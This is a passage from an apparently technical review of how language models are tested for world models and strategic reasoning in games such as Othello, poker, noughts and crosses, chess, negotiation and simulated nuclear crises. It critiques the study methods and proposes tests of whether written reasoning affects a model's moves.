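In the most positive of the recent Othello studies, Yuan and Søgaard had their seven language models produce two moves at a time instead of one. The error rate rose from below 0.1 per cent to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent for models trained on the full set of random games, and from 3–14 per cent to 22–37 per cent for models trained on championship games. Testing only one move had made these models look more reliable than they were, much as in the Manhattan experiment.

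Their main argument is that different models learned similar representations. They recorded two models' activations for the same games, looked for a linear function that turned one set into the other, and measured how closely the two sets then matched. For models trained on random games, the similarity was between 73 and 97 per cent. They conclude that this is stronger evidence for an Othello world model than probes had provided, because a probe might find a misleading pattern.

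But the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each. Yuan and Søgaard found that models with that much training on random games predicted an illegal move 27 to 38 per cent of the time. High similarity therefore can't show that two models share a correct representation of the board. They may share an incomplete one, or both may represent something simpler, such as the move number or which squares have already appeared in the move list. Comparing the activations for different move orders that lead to the same board would test this more directly.

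### How complete the model needs to be

No human player has a perfect model of every game, so failing to match an automaton exactly doesn't prove that a network has no world model. The compression test is especially strict because a pair of histories fails if the network accepts even one move in the 30 sampled continuations after one history but not after the other. Early in an Othello game, about 50 moves remain, so each pair involves about 1,500 checks. If the network's answers differed on one move in a thousand and the errors were independent, only about 22 per cent of pairs would pass. It would therefore help to report the share of individual moves that differ as well as the share of pairs that pass.

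Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe Othello-GPT as gradually building up the board over several layers while also using it, so each layer contains a version of the board with a different accuracy. On this view, a network can have a world model that is wrong about some squares, and it can compute that model using local rules.

But gaps in the internal model matter more when there is an opponent. A position that occurs once in a million games hardly affects the average error in text prediction, but an opponent who knows about it can steer the game towards it, as happened in the targeted attacks on the chess networks. An average score over typical games is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

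An experimenter can also run a compression test in a game without a board. Suppose the prompt in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma states that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and that there is always the same chance of another round. The opponent will copy the model's last move, so earlier rounds don't matter. Two histories that end with the same move by the model therefore leave the game in the same state, and the model should cooperate equally often after both. Repeating each history many times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

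Distinction is harder to test in this game, because cooperating can be the best choice whatever the model did last. The experimenter would have to ask the model separately what it expects the opponent to do next.

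## Separating what a model believes from what it plays

Asking a model what it expects its opponent to do, as well as which move it would make, helps to locate its mistakes. The model may predict the opponent's behavior wrongly, or it may predict correctly and then choose a move that doesn't follow from the prediction. Scoring only the move doesn't show which of these happened.

### Four places to go wrong

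A player first observes the rules and the moves so far. It then forms a belief about what it can't see, such as the opponent's cards or next move. It uses that belief to evaluate each of its possible moves, and then it moves.

Suppose a model repeatedly plays the game below against an opponent that chooses A with a fixed but hidden probability *q*. The numbers are the model's points.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
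|---|---|---|
| **Model plays A** | 8 | 1 |
| **Model plays B** | 2 | 5 |

On average, A earns 8*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q* points and B earns 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 3*q*, so B is better whenever *q* is below 0.4. If the opponent has chosen A in three of ten rounds, a reasonable estimate of *q* is 0.3. B then earns 4.1 points on average and A only 3.1. If the model plays A anyway, any of four mistakes could explain it:

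| Link | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Observation | The model misread the history as seven As |
| Belief | It counted three As but expected the opponent to switch to A |
| Evaluation | It expected B but compared only the highest payoff in each row, 8 and 5 |
| Move | It worked out that B was better but answered A because it favours that letter |

Mistakes can also cancel out. A model that misreads the history but favours the letter B will still make the right move when that move is labelled B, so good play doesn't prove that every step in its process works.

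### Internal and stated beliefs

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for the weak links in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model sees the payoffs and all past moves but not the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chooses.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
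- In The Chameleon, four players see the same list of 16 words, and all but one know which word is the secret. Each gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word.

Sobotka and colleagues prompted the models to give only a move, so the models could not write out any reasoning. They use "internal belief" to mean the estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe reads from the activations just before the move, whether or not the model uses that estimate. They compared it with the stated belief, which is the model's answer when asked about the same fact.

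The internal beliefs were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe.

This comparison favours the probes, however. The researchers trained them on games with known answers and chose the layer where they worked best, whereas the models answered without any such training. If an opponent has played A in both rounds so far, a model that simply counts will give A a probability of 100 per cent. But the researchers drew the opponents' probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so the best estimate on average is 75 per cent, and a trained probe can learn that correction. Fitting an equally simple correction to the stated beliefs would show how much of the gap remains.

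Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether their probes were doing the inference themselves. For Llama in the matrix games, they trained a linear predictor on the payoffs, past moves and other facts in the prompt. The predictor was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which require little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling which of two types of opponent the model faced, while the probe did clearly better. So the network had transformed the input in a way that made those two facts easier to predict. Training a probe on an untrained copy of the network would be a further check.

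The models' beliefs were less accurate when forming them took several steps. When the prompt gave the probabilities for each of two opponent types, probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when the probabilities also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", and was no better when the model had to derive each type's probabilities from a payoff matrix.

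Oddly, in that last condition Llama chose a best reply 94 per cent of the time and Qwen3 86 per cent. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history and payoffs without identifying the type. A simpler possibility is that almost any choice counts as a best reply. The task implies that each type plays the equilibrium of its own zero-sum game, and in both games in the example prompt, that equilibrium mixes the two moves. Against such an opponent, both of the model's moves earn the same on average (about 6.4 points in the first game).

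### Drift from Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief after new evidence. In one of the example prompts, the first type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each A should therefore multiply the odds of facing the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. On a logarithmic scale, the correct change is

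log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(0.63/0.28)

Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely changes in the models' beliefs correlated with the correct changes. The correlation for internal beliefs started higher than that for stated beliefs but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. The changes also became too small. For example, if a model makes only half the correct change on the logarithmic scale, an A multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25.

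Some of this drift may come from the probe, because the correct odds can become extreme after many rounds and a linear probe may be unable to track them. But the stated beliefs, which do not depend on a probe, drifted too. In a long negotiation, a model with this weakness would be slow to detect that the other side had changed its approach.

### From belief to move

To test whether beliefs affect moves, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the model's activations, pushing its internal belief towards a different opponent strategy. They then compared its choices with those it made when the opponent really followed that strategy. In the matrix games, the intervention brought the two sets of choices closer together in about 70 per cent of trials, where chance is 50 per cent. It had no clear effect on gpt-oss in poker, or on the models in The Chameleon, where the researchers had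 no trained probe.

Othello-GPT's moves followed changes to its internal board far more reliably. Part of the difference may be technical, because the Othello researchers altered several layers, while Sobotka and colleagues altered only one. They also left the opponent's past moves in the prompt, where later layers could read them again.

Their other test needs no intervention. In 1,000 matrix games, they calculated the best reply to the belief the probe had read and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best reply had the higher expected payoff in about 95 per cent of the games.

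The researchers scored the model on the probabilities it gave to both moves, so a model that gave the better move a probability of 90 per cent would still fall short of the best reply. A gain in 95 per cent of games therefore doesn't mean that the model preferred the wrong move in 95 per cent of them. The size of the gain is more informative. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best reply to the opponent's true probabilities scores 100, Llama scored 34.4. Replying optimally to its internal beliefs would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap, for a score of about 97.5.

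Part of the loss comes from Llama's preference for the letter A. When the best reply was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 per cent, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A after the researchers swapped the labels.

These results are stronger evidence that the models represent the situation than that they use the representation to choose. The payoff result shows that a model can fail to use information that is easy to extract, so poor play is weak evidence that a model lacks a world model. But it doesn't show that the models had a detailed representation of their opponents and ignored it, because the belief in question was the opponent's probabilities, which the simple predictor could estimate almost as well from the prompt.

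Newer models have less of this problem in small games. GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its payoff by playing the best reply to its own stated beliefs in 8.5 per cent of trials with two moves per player, but in 28.1 per cent with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing, showed little preference for particular letters, and their beliefs drifted more slowly.

### Separating the links by behaviour alone

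An experimenter without access to a model's activations can take belief out of the test by telling the model what to expect from its opponent. Any remaining mistake must then come from reading the game, evaluating the moves or choosing one. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, did this with eight models by specifying how deeply the opponent reasons. A player at depth 1 plays the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random, a player at depth 2 plays the best reply to an opponent at depth 1, and so on.

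One of their games is a payoff matrix without a story, designed to rule out recall. Both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| **B** | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| **C** | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
| **D** | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
| **E** | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| **F** | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 |

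Row C has the highest average, so a row player at depth 1 chooses it. A column player at depth 1 chooses K for the same reason, and the best reply to K is B. Carrying on in this way gives a different row for each depth up to six:

| Depth of the row player | Expects the opponent to play | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At random | C |
| 2 | K | B |
| 3 | N | D |
| 4 | O | E |
| 5 | P | F |
| 6 | M | A |

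The row a model chooses therefore shows how far it followed the instructions. Row A is the exception, because a model that only looked for the largest number, 96, would also choose it. The game also can't show how a model handles a conflict of interest, because the players always receive the same payoff.

Most of the models could find the best reply at fairly deep levels in this game and two well-known ones, and the reasoning models did so more reliably. In the game of guessing a fraction of the average, many mistakes came from arithmetic. If the target is two thirds of the average and a random player averages 50, a player at depth 5 should guess 50 × (2/3)⁵, or about 6.6. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli accepted answers within 5 per cent of the correct number, and widening this to 10 per cent often improved the scores noticeably. These models predicted the other players' guesses correctly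 but miscalculated the reply, which is a failure of evaluation.

When the researchers let the models form their own expectations, most stopped at depth 3 or 4, although many could go further. o3's choices fitted depth 2 against a human, but it played the equilibrium against an expert or a copy of itself. A shallow guess can therefore reflect a belief about the opponent rather than a limit on reasoning. But the researchers inferred these beliefs partly from the moves, which works only if the model evaluates its moves correctly. Telling the model what to expect avoids that assumption.

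In a third game, several models failed at the step from reasoning to move. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, which earns 39. An opponent who foresees this will ask for 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. In equilibrium, players randomise over the numbers from 15 to 20. Several models referred to the equilibrium in their reasoning but then chose the same one or few numbers almost every time.

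These results look better than those of Sobotka and colleagues, but the models had an easier task. They were told the opponent's reasoning level and could usually work out a reply in writing. In the Sobotka study, Llama and the other models had to infer the opponent's behaviour from past moves and answer immediately.

### Learning noughts and crosses by reward

Training can greatly improve a model's moves without making the strategic facts behind them easier to read from its activations. Nagar and Tan trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on noughts and crosses. The table shows how often the models chose a best move before and after training.

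| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | 27.3% |

The larger Qwen model also learned to play whole games. Before training, it lost 121 of 160 games by making an illegal or unreadable move. After training, it lost none of its 154 games that way, and it drew all 16 games against one of the smaller commercial models.

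Memorising positions can't explain the gain. Nagar and Tan trained another copy of the model after removing certain boards, and their rotations and reflections, from the training data. It chose a best move on 71.9 per cent of the removed boards and 72.9 per cent of the boards it had trained on.

Yet training did little to improve the model's representation of strategy. The researchers used probes to sort boards into categories such as "must block" and "guaranteed win", which includes many forks, where a player can threaten two lines at once. The probes scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They identified whose turn it was perfectly both times. The model's activations also did not group rotated and reflected versions of the same board together.

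The trained model's moves were also inconsistent across symmetric boards. If a model plays the top-left corner, it should play the top-right corner when the board is rotated a quarter turn clockwise. The trained model's moves matched in this way on only 56.7 per cent of symmetric pairs from its training boards and 57.7 per cent of pairs from unseen groups. A good player need not always match, because some positions have several best moves, but the rate was still about 60 per cent when each board had only one.

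That rate does not show that the model ignores symmetry altogether. On boards with only one best move, the model found it about 62 per cent of the time. If its successes on two versions of a board were independent, it would get both right 0.62² = 38 per cent of the time. The actual rate is higher, perhaps because the model makes some use of symmetry, or because some positions are hard whichever way round they are.

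The trained models also had trouble reading the board. The larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 50.3 per cent when it received the board as a text drawing instead of a description in words, although the best moves were the same.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the training strengthened the models' use of facts already plain from the prompt. The evidence is limited to small models, one training method and a game with only 5,478 legal positions. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would miss a fork that the model worked out while writing.

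### Correcting for chance

A high score in positions with few legal moves is weak evidence of skill, because most or all of those moves are often equally good. When the larger Qwen model had at most two legal moves, it chose a best move 83.1 per cent of the time, but a player who picked legal moves at random would do so 76.0 per cent of the time. With five or more legal moves, the model's rate fell to 63.6 per cent and the random player's to 39.2 per cent.

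The usual correction is to calculate how much of the gap between random and perfect play the model closes:

skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Legal moves | Accuracy | Chance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 83.1% | 76.0% | 7.1 / 24.0 = 29.6% |
| Five or more | 63.6% | 39.2% | 24.4 / 60.8 = 40.1% |

The model therefore showed more skill in the positions where its accuracy was lower. Nagar and Tan give almost identical figures, 29.7 and 40.2 per cent, presumably because they used unrounded numbers. The 70 per cent success rate for altering internal beliefs in matrix games becomes 40 per cent by the same formula.

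For each position, an experimenter should calculate the probability that a random legal move is a best move, because it depends on the number of best moves as well as the number of legal ones. Positions where every legal move is equally good can't show skill, so the experimenter should leave them out.

### The repair test

Once an experimenter suspects a weak link, the most direct check is to do that part of the work for the model and see whether its play improves. In the example with payoffs of 8, 1, 2 and 5, the repairs would be:

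| Repair | What the experimenter supplies | Links it bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| State | The opponent chose A in three of ten rounds | Observation |
| Belief | The opponent will choose A with probability 0.3 | Observation and belief |
| Values | A earns 3.1 points on average and B earns 4.1 | Observation, belief and evaluation |
| Search program | A program that works out the values and makes the move | Evaluation and move |

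The first three repairs form a sequence: supplying the state, then the beliefs, then the value of each move. If supplying the state doesn't help but supplying the beliefs restores good play, the model is failing to form correct beliefs. If only the values help, the model can't evaluate its moves correctly, though its beliefs may be wrong too. A model that still plays A after reading that B earns more is failing to use the values when it chooses a move. The search program needs a state and beliefs as input, so the experimenter can run it once with the model's own and once with the correct ones.

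Sobotka and colleagues tried two of these repairs. Writing the internal beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and reduced Llama's preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. In the matrix games, simply calculating the best reply to the same beliefs brought payoffs close to the maximum. The main fault in those games must therefore arise after the model forms its beliefs, when it evaluates its options or chooses a move.

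Telling the model the opponent's probabilities may improve its play by reminding it to calculate expected payoffs, as well as by giving it a belief about the opponent. The experimenter can check whether the model uses the probabilities by giving it false ones. If the prompt gives the opponent a 0.7 probability of choosing A, the expected payoff is 5.9 points for A and 2.9 for B, so a model that uses this information will switch to A. If the model plays B with both the true and false probabilities, it isn't using them.

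### Letting the model write the rules and a program search

Board games need a more elaborate search program, which must be given the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Murphy and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the rules as Python code, using a description of the game and records of play. A search program then used the code to simulate many possible continuations and choose a move. The language model therefore supplied the world model, while the search program did the looking ahead.

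*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists what such code must provide. It has to return the legal moves, the position after a move, whose turn it is, the final payoffs and what each player can see. Games with hidden information also need a function that generates a complete history consistent with what a player has seen. In poker, this means dealing the opponents cards that could be in their hands. This function serves as the belief link, and it can follow the rules of the game but still be naive. If it deals every possible card equally often, a large bet won't raise the search's estimate that the opponent has a strong hand.

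*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that generated code combined with search played better than the language model alone on a set of new board games, and it reproduces this result in noughts and crosses and Connect Four. In such a case, the language model can state the rules well enough but is weak at evaluating moves. The new board games are the better evidence because programs for the other two games are common online, and a model could write one from memory.

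Developers usually check the generated code by comparing its predictions with what happens in random games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* finds that passing this check does not guarantee good play. One reason is that the check can miss a rare rule. If a rule matters in one of every 1,000 positions that random play reaches, code that omits it will still predict 99.9 per cent of positions correctly, and a check of 1,000 independent positions will miss the error 37 per cent of the time. But a search program looks for winning moves, so if omitting the rule makes an illegal or losing move look like a win, the program may steer the game towards that move whenever it can.

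A better check is to run the same search program twice, once with the model's code for the game and once with a correct version, and compare the scores. Any difference comes from errors in the rules the model wrote. If the scores match but the model still plays badly without the search program, it can write the rules accurately enough for the search, but it may not use them when it answers with a move alone.

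## Testing whether written reasoning changes the move

An experimenter can study a model's written explanation of its move without access to the network's activations. But the model could produce the same explanation even if the move was fixed beforehand. To find out whether the written reasoning affects the move, the experimenter has to remove or change the reasoning and see whether the move changes.

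### Reasoning in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied what models write when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Both players moved at the same time, and each turn had three steps:

1. In the *reflection*, the model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
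2. In the *forecast*, it predicted the opponent's next action.
3. In the *decision*, it announced what it intended to do and chose its real action, which could be different. It also had to explain how the action fitted its forecast.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. They saw a description of each action but not the number the software used to score it. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Some scenarios also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table shows how many games each model won against the other two.

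| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's win rate was therefore 0 per cent without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become aggressive in another. But these percentages come from only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random across those games, a split this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. Chance also affected the games, because the software sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. In two of GPT-5.2's six wins, an accident turned its last move into an all-out nuclear attack.

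The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, the model reads that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, it reads that the country is threatened with destruction and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. To do so, an experimenter would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

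The games have no known best strategy to compare the models' moves against. Payne's software also rewards escalation directly, so a model's win rate partly measures how willing it was to escalate. An experimenter could test a few fixed rules, such as always going one step above the opponent's last action, to see how often a player can win without reasoning.

### Did the models work out the logic of escalation?

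The models in Payne's study wrote about escalation ladders, nuclear thresholds and the advantage of being more willing than the opponent to take the next step, ideas that the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn made famous. They also discussed credibility and the value of seeming unpredictable, which the economist Thomas Schelling had analysed. The prompts did not explain how to use these ideas, and Payne infers that the models "extracted Kahn-style strategic logic from the situation at hand".

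Recall explains the same text at least as well. Kahn's and Schelling's ideas appear throughout decades of writing about nuclear strategy, and the models used the same vocabulary. Payne based the two fictional states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so a model could easily recognise which literature applied. In his conclusion, he says that the models' abilities probably come partly from the strategic literature in their training data.

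The prompts also supplied some of the ideas. Payne notes that they mention "escalation control" and "action rung". One leader's profile describes him as unpredictable in a way that keeps adversaries guessing. In this role, Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a tool, and Claude made a similar remark. Payne also counts the argument that an opportunity may not come again as evidence that the models reasoned as theories of rising powers predict. But in its own explanation, Claude attributes that wording to the scenario.

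Payne answers that the prompts can't have determined the models' behaviour, because the three models played very differently when given the same prompts. This is a good argument that the prompts aren't the whole explanation, but a weaker one against recall, since differently trained models could take different advice from the same books, as they could in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. A better test would make the famous advice about escalation wrong, for example by having the side that escalated further lose territory and saying so in the prompt. A model that reasoned from the situation would stop trying to outdo its opponent, while one that relied on remembered advice might carry on.

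Whether the reasoning affected the actions is a separate question from where it came from. Payne points out that the models wrote their reflections and forecasts before receiving them as input to the decision. This shows that the text was available when a model chose its action, but not that the model used it. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then escalated to a threat against the enemy's cities. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly recognised that its position was getting worse but still held back. Payne accepts that GPT-5.2's behaviour complicates the case for a link between reasoning and action.

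His three-step design would make a direct test easy. The experimenter could keep the situation the same, replace a forecast of restraint with a forecast of nuclear attack, and rerun only the decision step. If the action stayed the same over many trials, the forecast probably had little influence on it.

### Scoring the reasoning in generated card games

With enough written reasoning, researchers can at least check whether some kinds of reasoning are associated with better play. Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score 9,778 explanations from their generated card games. The model gave each explanation separate scores from 0 to 3 for reasoning about the opponent, reasoning about the player's own hand and planning later moves. An explanation that ignored the future got 0 for planning, and one that worked through at least two "if this happens" branches got 3.

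An extra point for reasoning about the hand was worth 1.15 chips more in games where private cards mattered most than in other games. An extra point for planning was worth 0.93 chips more in games where the best move depended most on later play. Reasoning about the opponent had no clear benefit, even in games where it should have mattered most. Scores from four judges from three model families showed the same pattern on a smaller set of explanations. But the pattern was not statistically clear when Shadarevian and colleagues used an earlier set of measures of game complexity.

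These are correlations, and they can arise even if the reasoning has no effect. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a strong hand that decides the game. The model is likely to write about the hand and also likely to win, but it might have made the same move without writing anything.

Even a correct calculation may not determine the move. One of the games uses a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium in writing. A player with the king bets, a player with the jack bluffs nine times out of 13, and a player with the queen then does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 folded its queens. Its calculation did not favor folding over calling, so something else must have determined the choice.

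### Forbidding written reasoning

The simplest test is to let the model answer only with a move. If it then plays worse, either the written reasoning helped or the restriction caused some other problem, such as answers in the wrong format.

In *The Price of Thought* (2025), Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off in three negotiation games. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that each values differently. In Clean Up, each player sees only their own grid, and together they rearrange the objects until the grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players agree on which items to keep within a weight limit. The same model played both sides. The table shows average scores out of 100 across the three games in English, German and Italian.

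| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 |

Five of the six did better with reasoning on, as the reasoning account predicts. But for Qwen and Llama, the two columns come from different models. Hakimov and colleagues compared Llama with a version that other developers had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and they suspect that this extra training caused its lower score. The results for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude are better evidence, because only the reasoning setting changed.

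The scores also combine two abilities, following the rules and negotiating well. Hakimov and colleagues multiplied the share of games a model completed according to the rules by the quality of its results in those games. A model that completes 60 per cent of its games, with results of quality 80, scores 48. If it completes 95 per cent, it scores 76, although its deals are no better. Qwen's score in the English version of the balloon game rose from 0 to 88.7, and much of that rise could come from better rule-following. As with illegal moves in chess, the experimenter should look at the two parts separately.

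With reasoning switched off, the models still exchanged messages, and some versions of the balloon game asked them to write down their strategy whether reasoning was on or off. Writing down a strategy may have made up for some of the missing reasoning, which would explain why GPT-5 gained 56 points from reasoning in the English version of Deal or No Deal but only 18 in the balloon game. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude gained 4 points in Deal or No Deal and 58 in the balloon game.

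Because each model played both sides, turning reasoning on also gave it a better partner. Pairing the model with the same fixed partner, with reasoning on and then off, would show how much its own moves improved. The scores mostly reward agreements that are good for both sides, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model outplay an opponent.

### Changing the reasoning budget

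An experimenter can also vary how much reasoning the model can write before it moves. If written reasoning matters, raising the limit should improve play until the model has enough room to finish, and problems that need more steps should need a higher limit.

Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning on their three classes of chess position. They measured how much the extra reasoning reduced average centipawn loss, then divided that reduction by the number of tokens used.

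| | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens used per position | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |
| Reduction per 1,000 tokens (percentage points) | 22.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Reasoning greatly improved play in every class, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 does not just recall its moves. But Pleiss and colleagues stress the last row, which shows that the gain per token falls as positions become less familiar. They suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised, and helps it less in working out something new.

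The last row can't support that conclusion, because the measure almost guarantees the decline. A model can't reduce its loss by more than 100 per cent. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly on random placements, its 16,953 tokens would have reduced the loss by only 5.9 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, far below the 22.5 for familiar positions. GPT-5 also set the length of its own reasoning. Harder positions take more reasoning, so the lower gain per token may just mean that the random placements were harder.

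The order reverses if we count centipawns instead of percentages. GPT-5 saved roughly 12 centipawns per 1,000 tokens on familiar positions and 32 on random placements. Pleiss and colleagues prefer percentages because the model had much more room for improvement on random placements. That is a fair objection to counting centipawns, but this difference in room for improvement means that neither measure can show whether reasoning works less well in unfamiliar positions.

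The figures are also averages over all the tokens used, so they don't show what another 1,000 tokens would add. To find out, an experimenter would have to test several token limits on the same positions and plot the loss at each. If the curve flattened early, while the model was still playing badly, that would be better evidence that more reasoning no longer helps.

Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings in their card games. Each model played the same opponents on identical deals at both settings, which removes much of the luck. They measured gains in chips per game.

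| Model | Gain from more reasoning | 95% interval | Pairs of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant, and its narrow interval is misleading because three games are too few to show how much the gain varies between games. If more reasoning had no effect, all four averages would still be positive one time in 16. The results fit the reasoning account, but they are weaker evidence for it than the chess results. They also compare less reasoning with more, so they don't show how the models would have played with none.

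The number of tokens is a poor measure of how much work a model has done. Hakimov and colleagues used GPT-5 to check other models' reasoning for loops, meaning actions or thoughts repeated at least three times. It found loops in 60 per cent of Qwen's reasoning texts but almost never in Claude's. A larger token budget may therefore produce mostly repetition. A strict limit can also mislead if it cuts a model off before it has answered, as happened to Claude in the chess study.

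In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason about chess, with rewards based on how highly a specialised chess network rated the chosen moves. The models improved but levelled off far below expert play. The researchers think this happened because pretraining had not given the models a good enough understanding of chess. If so, a model needs an adequate representation of the game before more practice at reasoning can help much.

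### Replacing the reasoning with filler

A model that writes 1,000 tokens before it moves runs its network 1,000 more times. Those extra runs could improve the move even if the words didn't matter. To separate the two effects, the experimenter replaces the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, and then asks for the move.

Suppose a model finds the best move 40 per cent of the time without reasoning, 45 per cent with filler text and 80 per cent with its own reasoning. The extra computation then accounts for 5 percentage points of the 40-point improvement, and the content of the reasoning accounts for the other 35. If filler worked as well as reasoning, the improvement would come from computation that the model doesn't write down.

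We should expect filler to help least with problems that need many steps in sequence, such as a long backward induction. A dot carries no intermediate result for the next run to build on, so the whole chain of steps has to fit within the network's layers.

A row of dots is also unlike the text that normally comes before the model's answer, so it may disrupt that answer. The experimenter can check this with a second kind of filler, such as a fluent passage about an unrelated subject. If both kinds make the model play worse than it does with no reasoning, the test mainly measures disruption.

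### Cutting the reasoning short

To find when a model settles on its move, the experimenter can stop its reasoning after a quarter, half and three quarters of the text and require a move each time. If the model gives its final move at every stop, the text after the first quarter probably didn't change its choice. If the move changes just after a particular calculation, that calculation may have caused the change.

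A model's answers with and without written reasoning can agree by chance. Suppose a poker-playing model calls 80 per cent of the time in both conditions. Even if the two answers were unrelated, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of cases. Agreement of 84 per cent is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Early agreement is also uninformative in easy games, where a quick guess and a careful calculation lead to the same move. The best test cases are ones where the model's immediate answer differs from its answer after reasoning. The experimenter also has to make sure that the model stops reasoning, because if it can write even a sentence before its move, it may finish the calculation there.

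To run the same test in the nuclear crisis games, researchers would ask the models for an action after the reflection and again after the forecast. If the two actions were nearly always the same, writing the forecast would have had little effect on the models' decisions.

### Inserting an error

Cutting the written reasoning short shows when a model settles on a move, but not which facts it used. To identify those facts, the experimenter can change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

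The three-card game offers a good case. DeepSeek V3.1 held the queen and had to decide whether to call a bet. It wrote that the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king, calculated that calling would gain chips on average, and called. In equilibrium, a player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times out of 13, so the chance that a bet comes from the jack is

(9/13) / (1 + 9/13) = 9/22, or about 41 per cent

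This is also the point at which calling and folding are equally good. DeepSeek's estimate of 50 per cent was above it, so calling followed from the estimate. If the experimenter changes the 50 per cent to 25 per cent, calling should lose chips on average. Three things could happen next:

- The model folds. Its move depends on the estimate in the text.
- The model calls without mentioning the change. The estimate probably had little effect on its choice.
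- The model notices the change and restores the 50 per cent. It has read the text but can also work out the estimate again from the prompt, so the trial doesn't show whether its original move depended on the written number.

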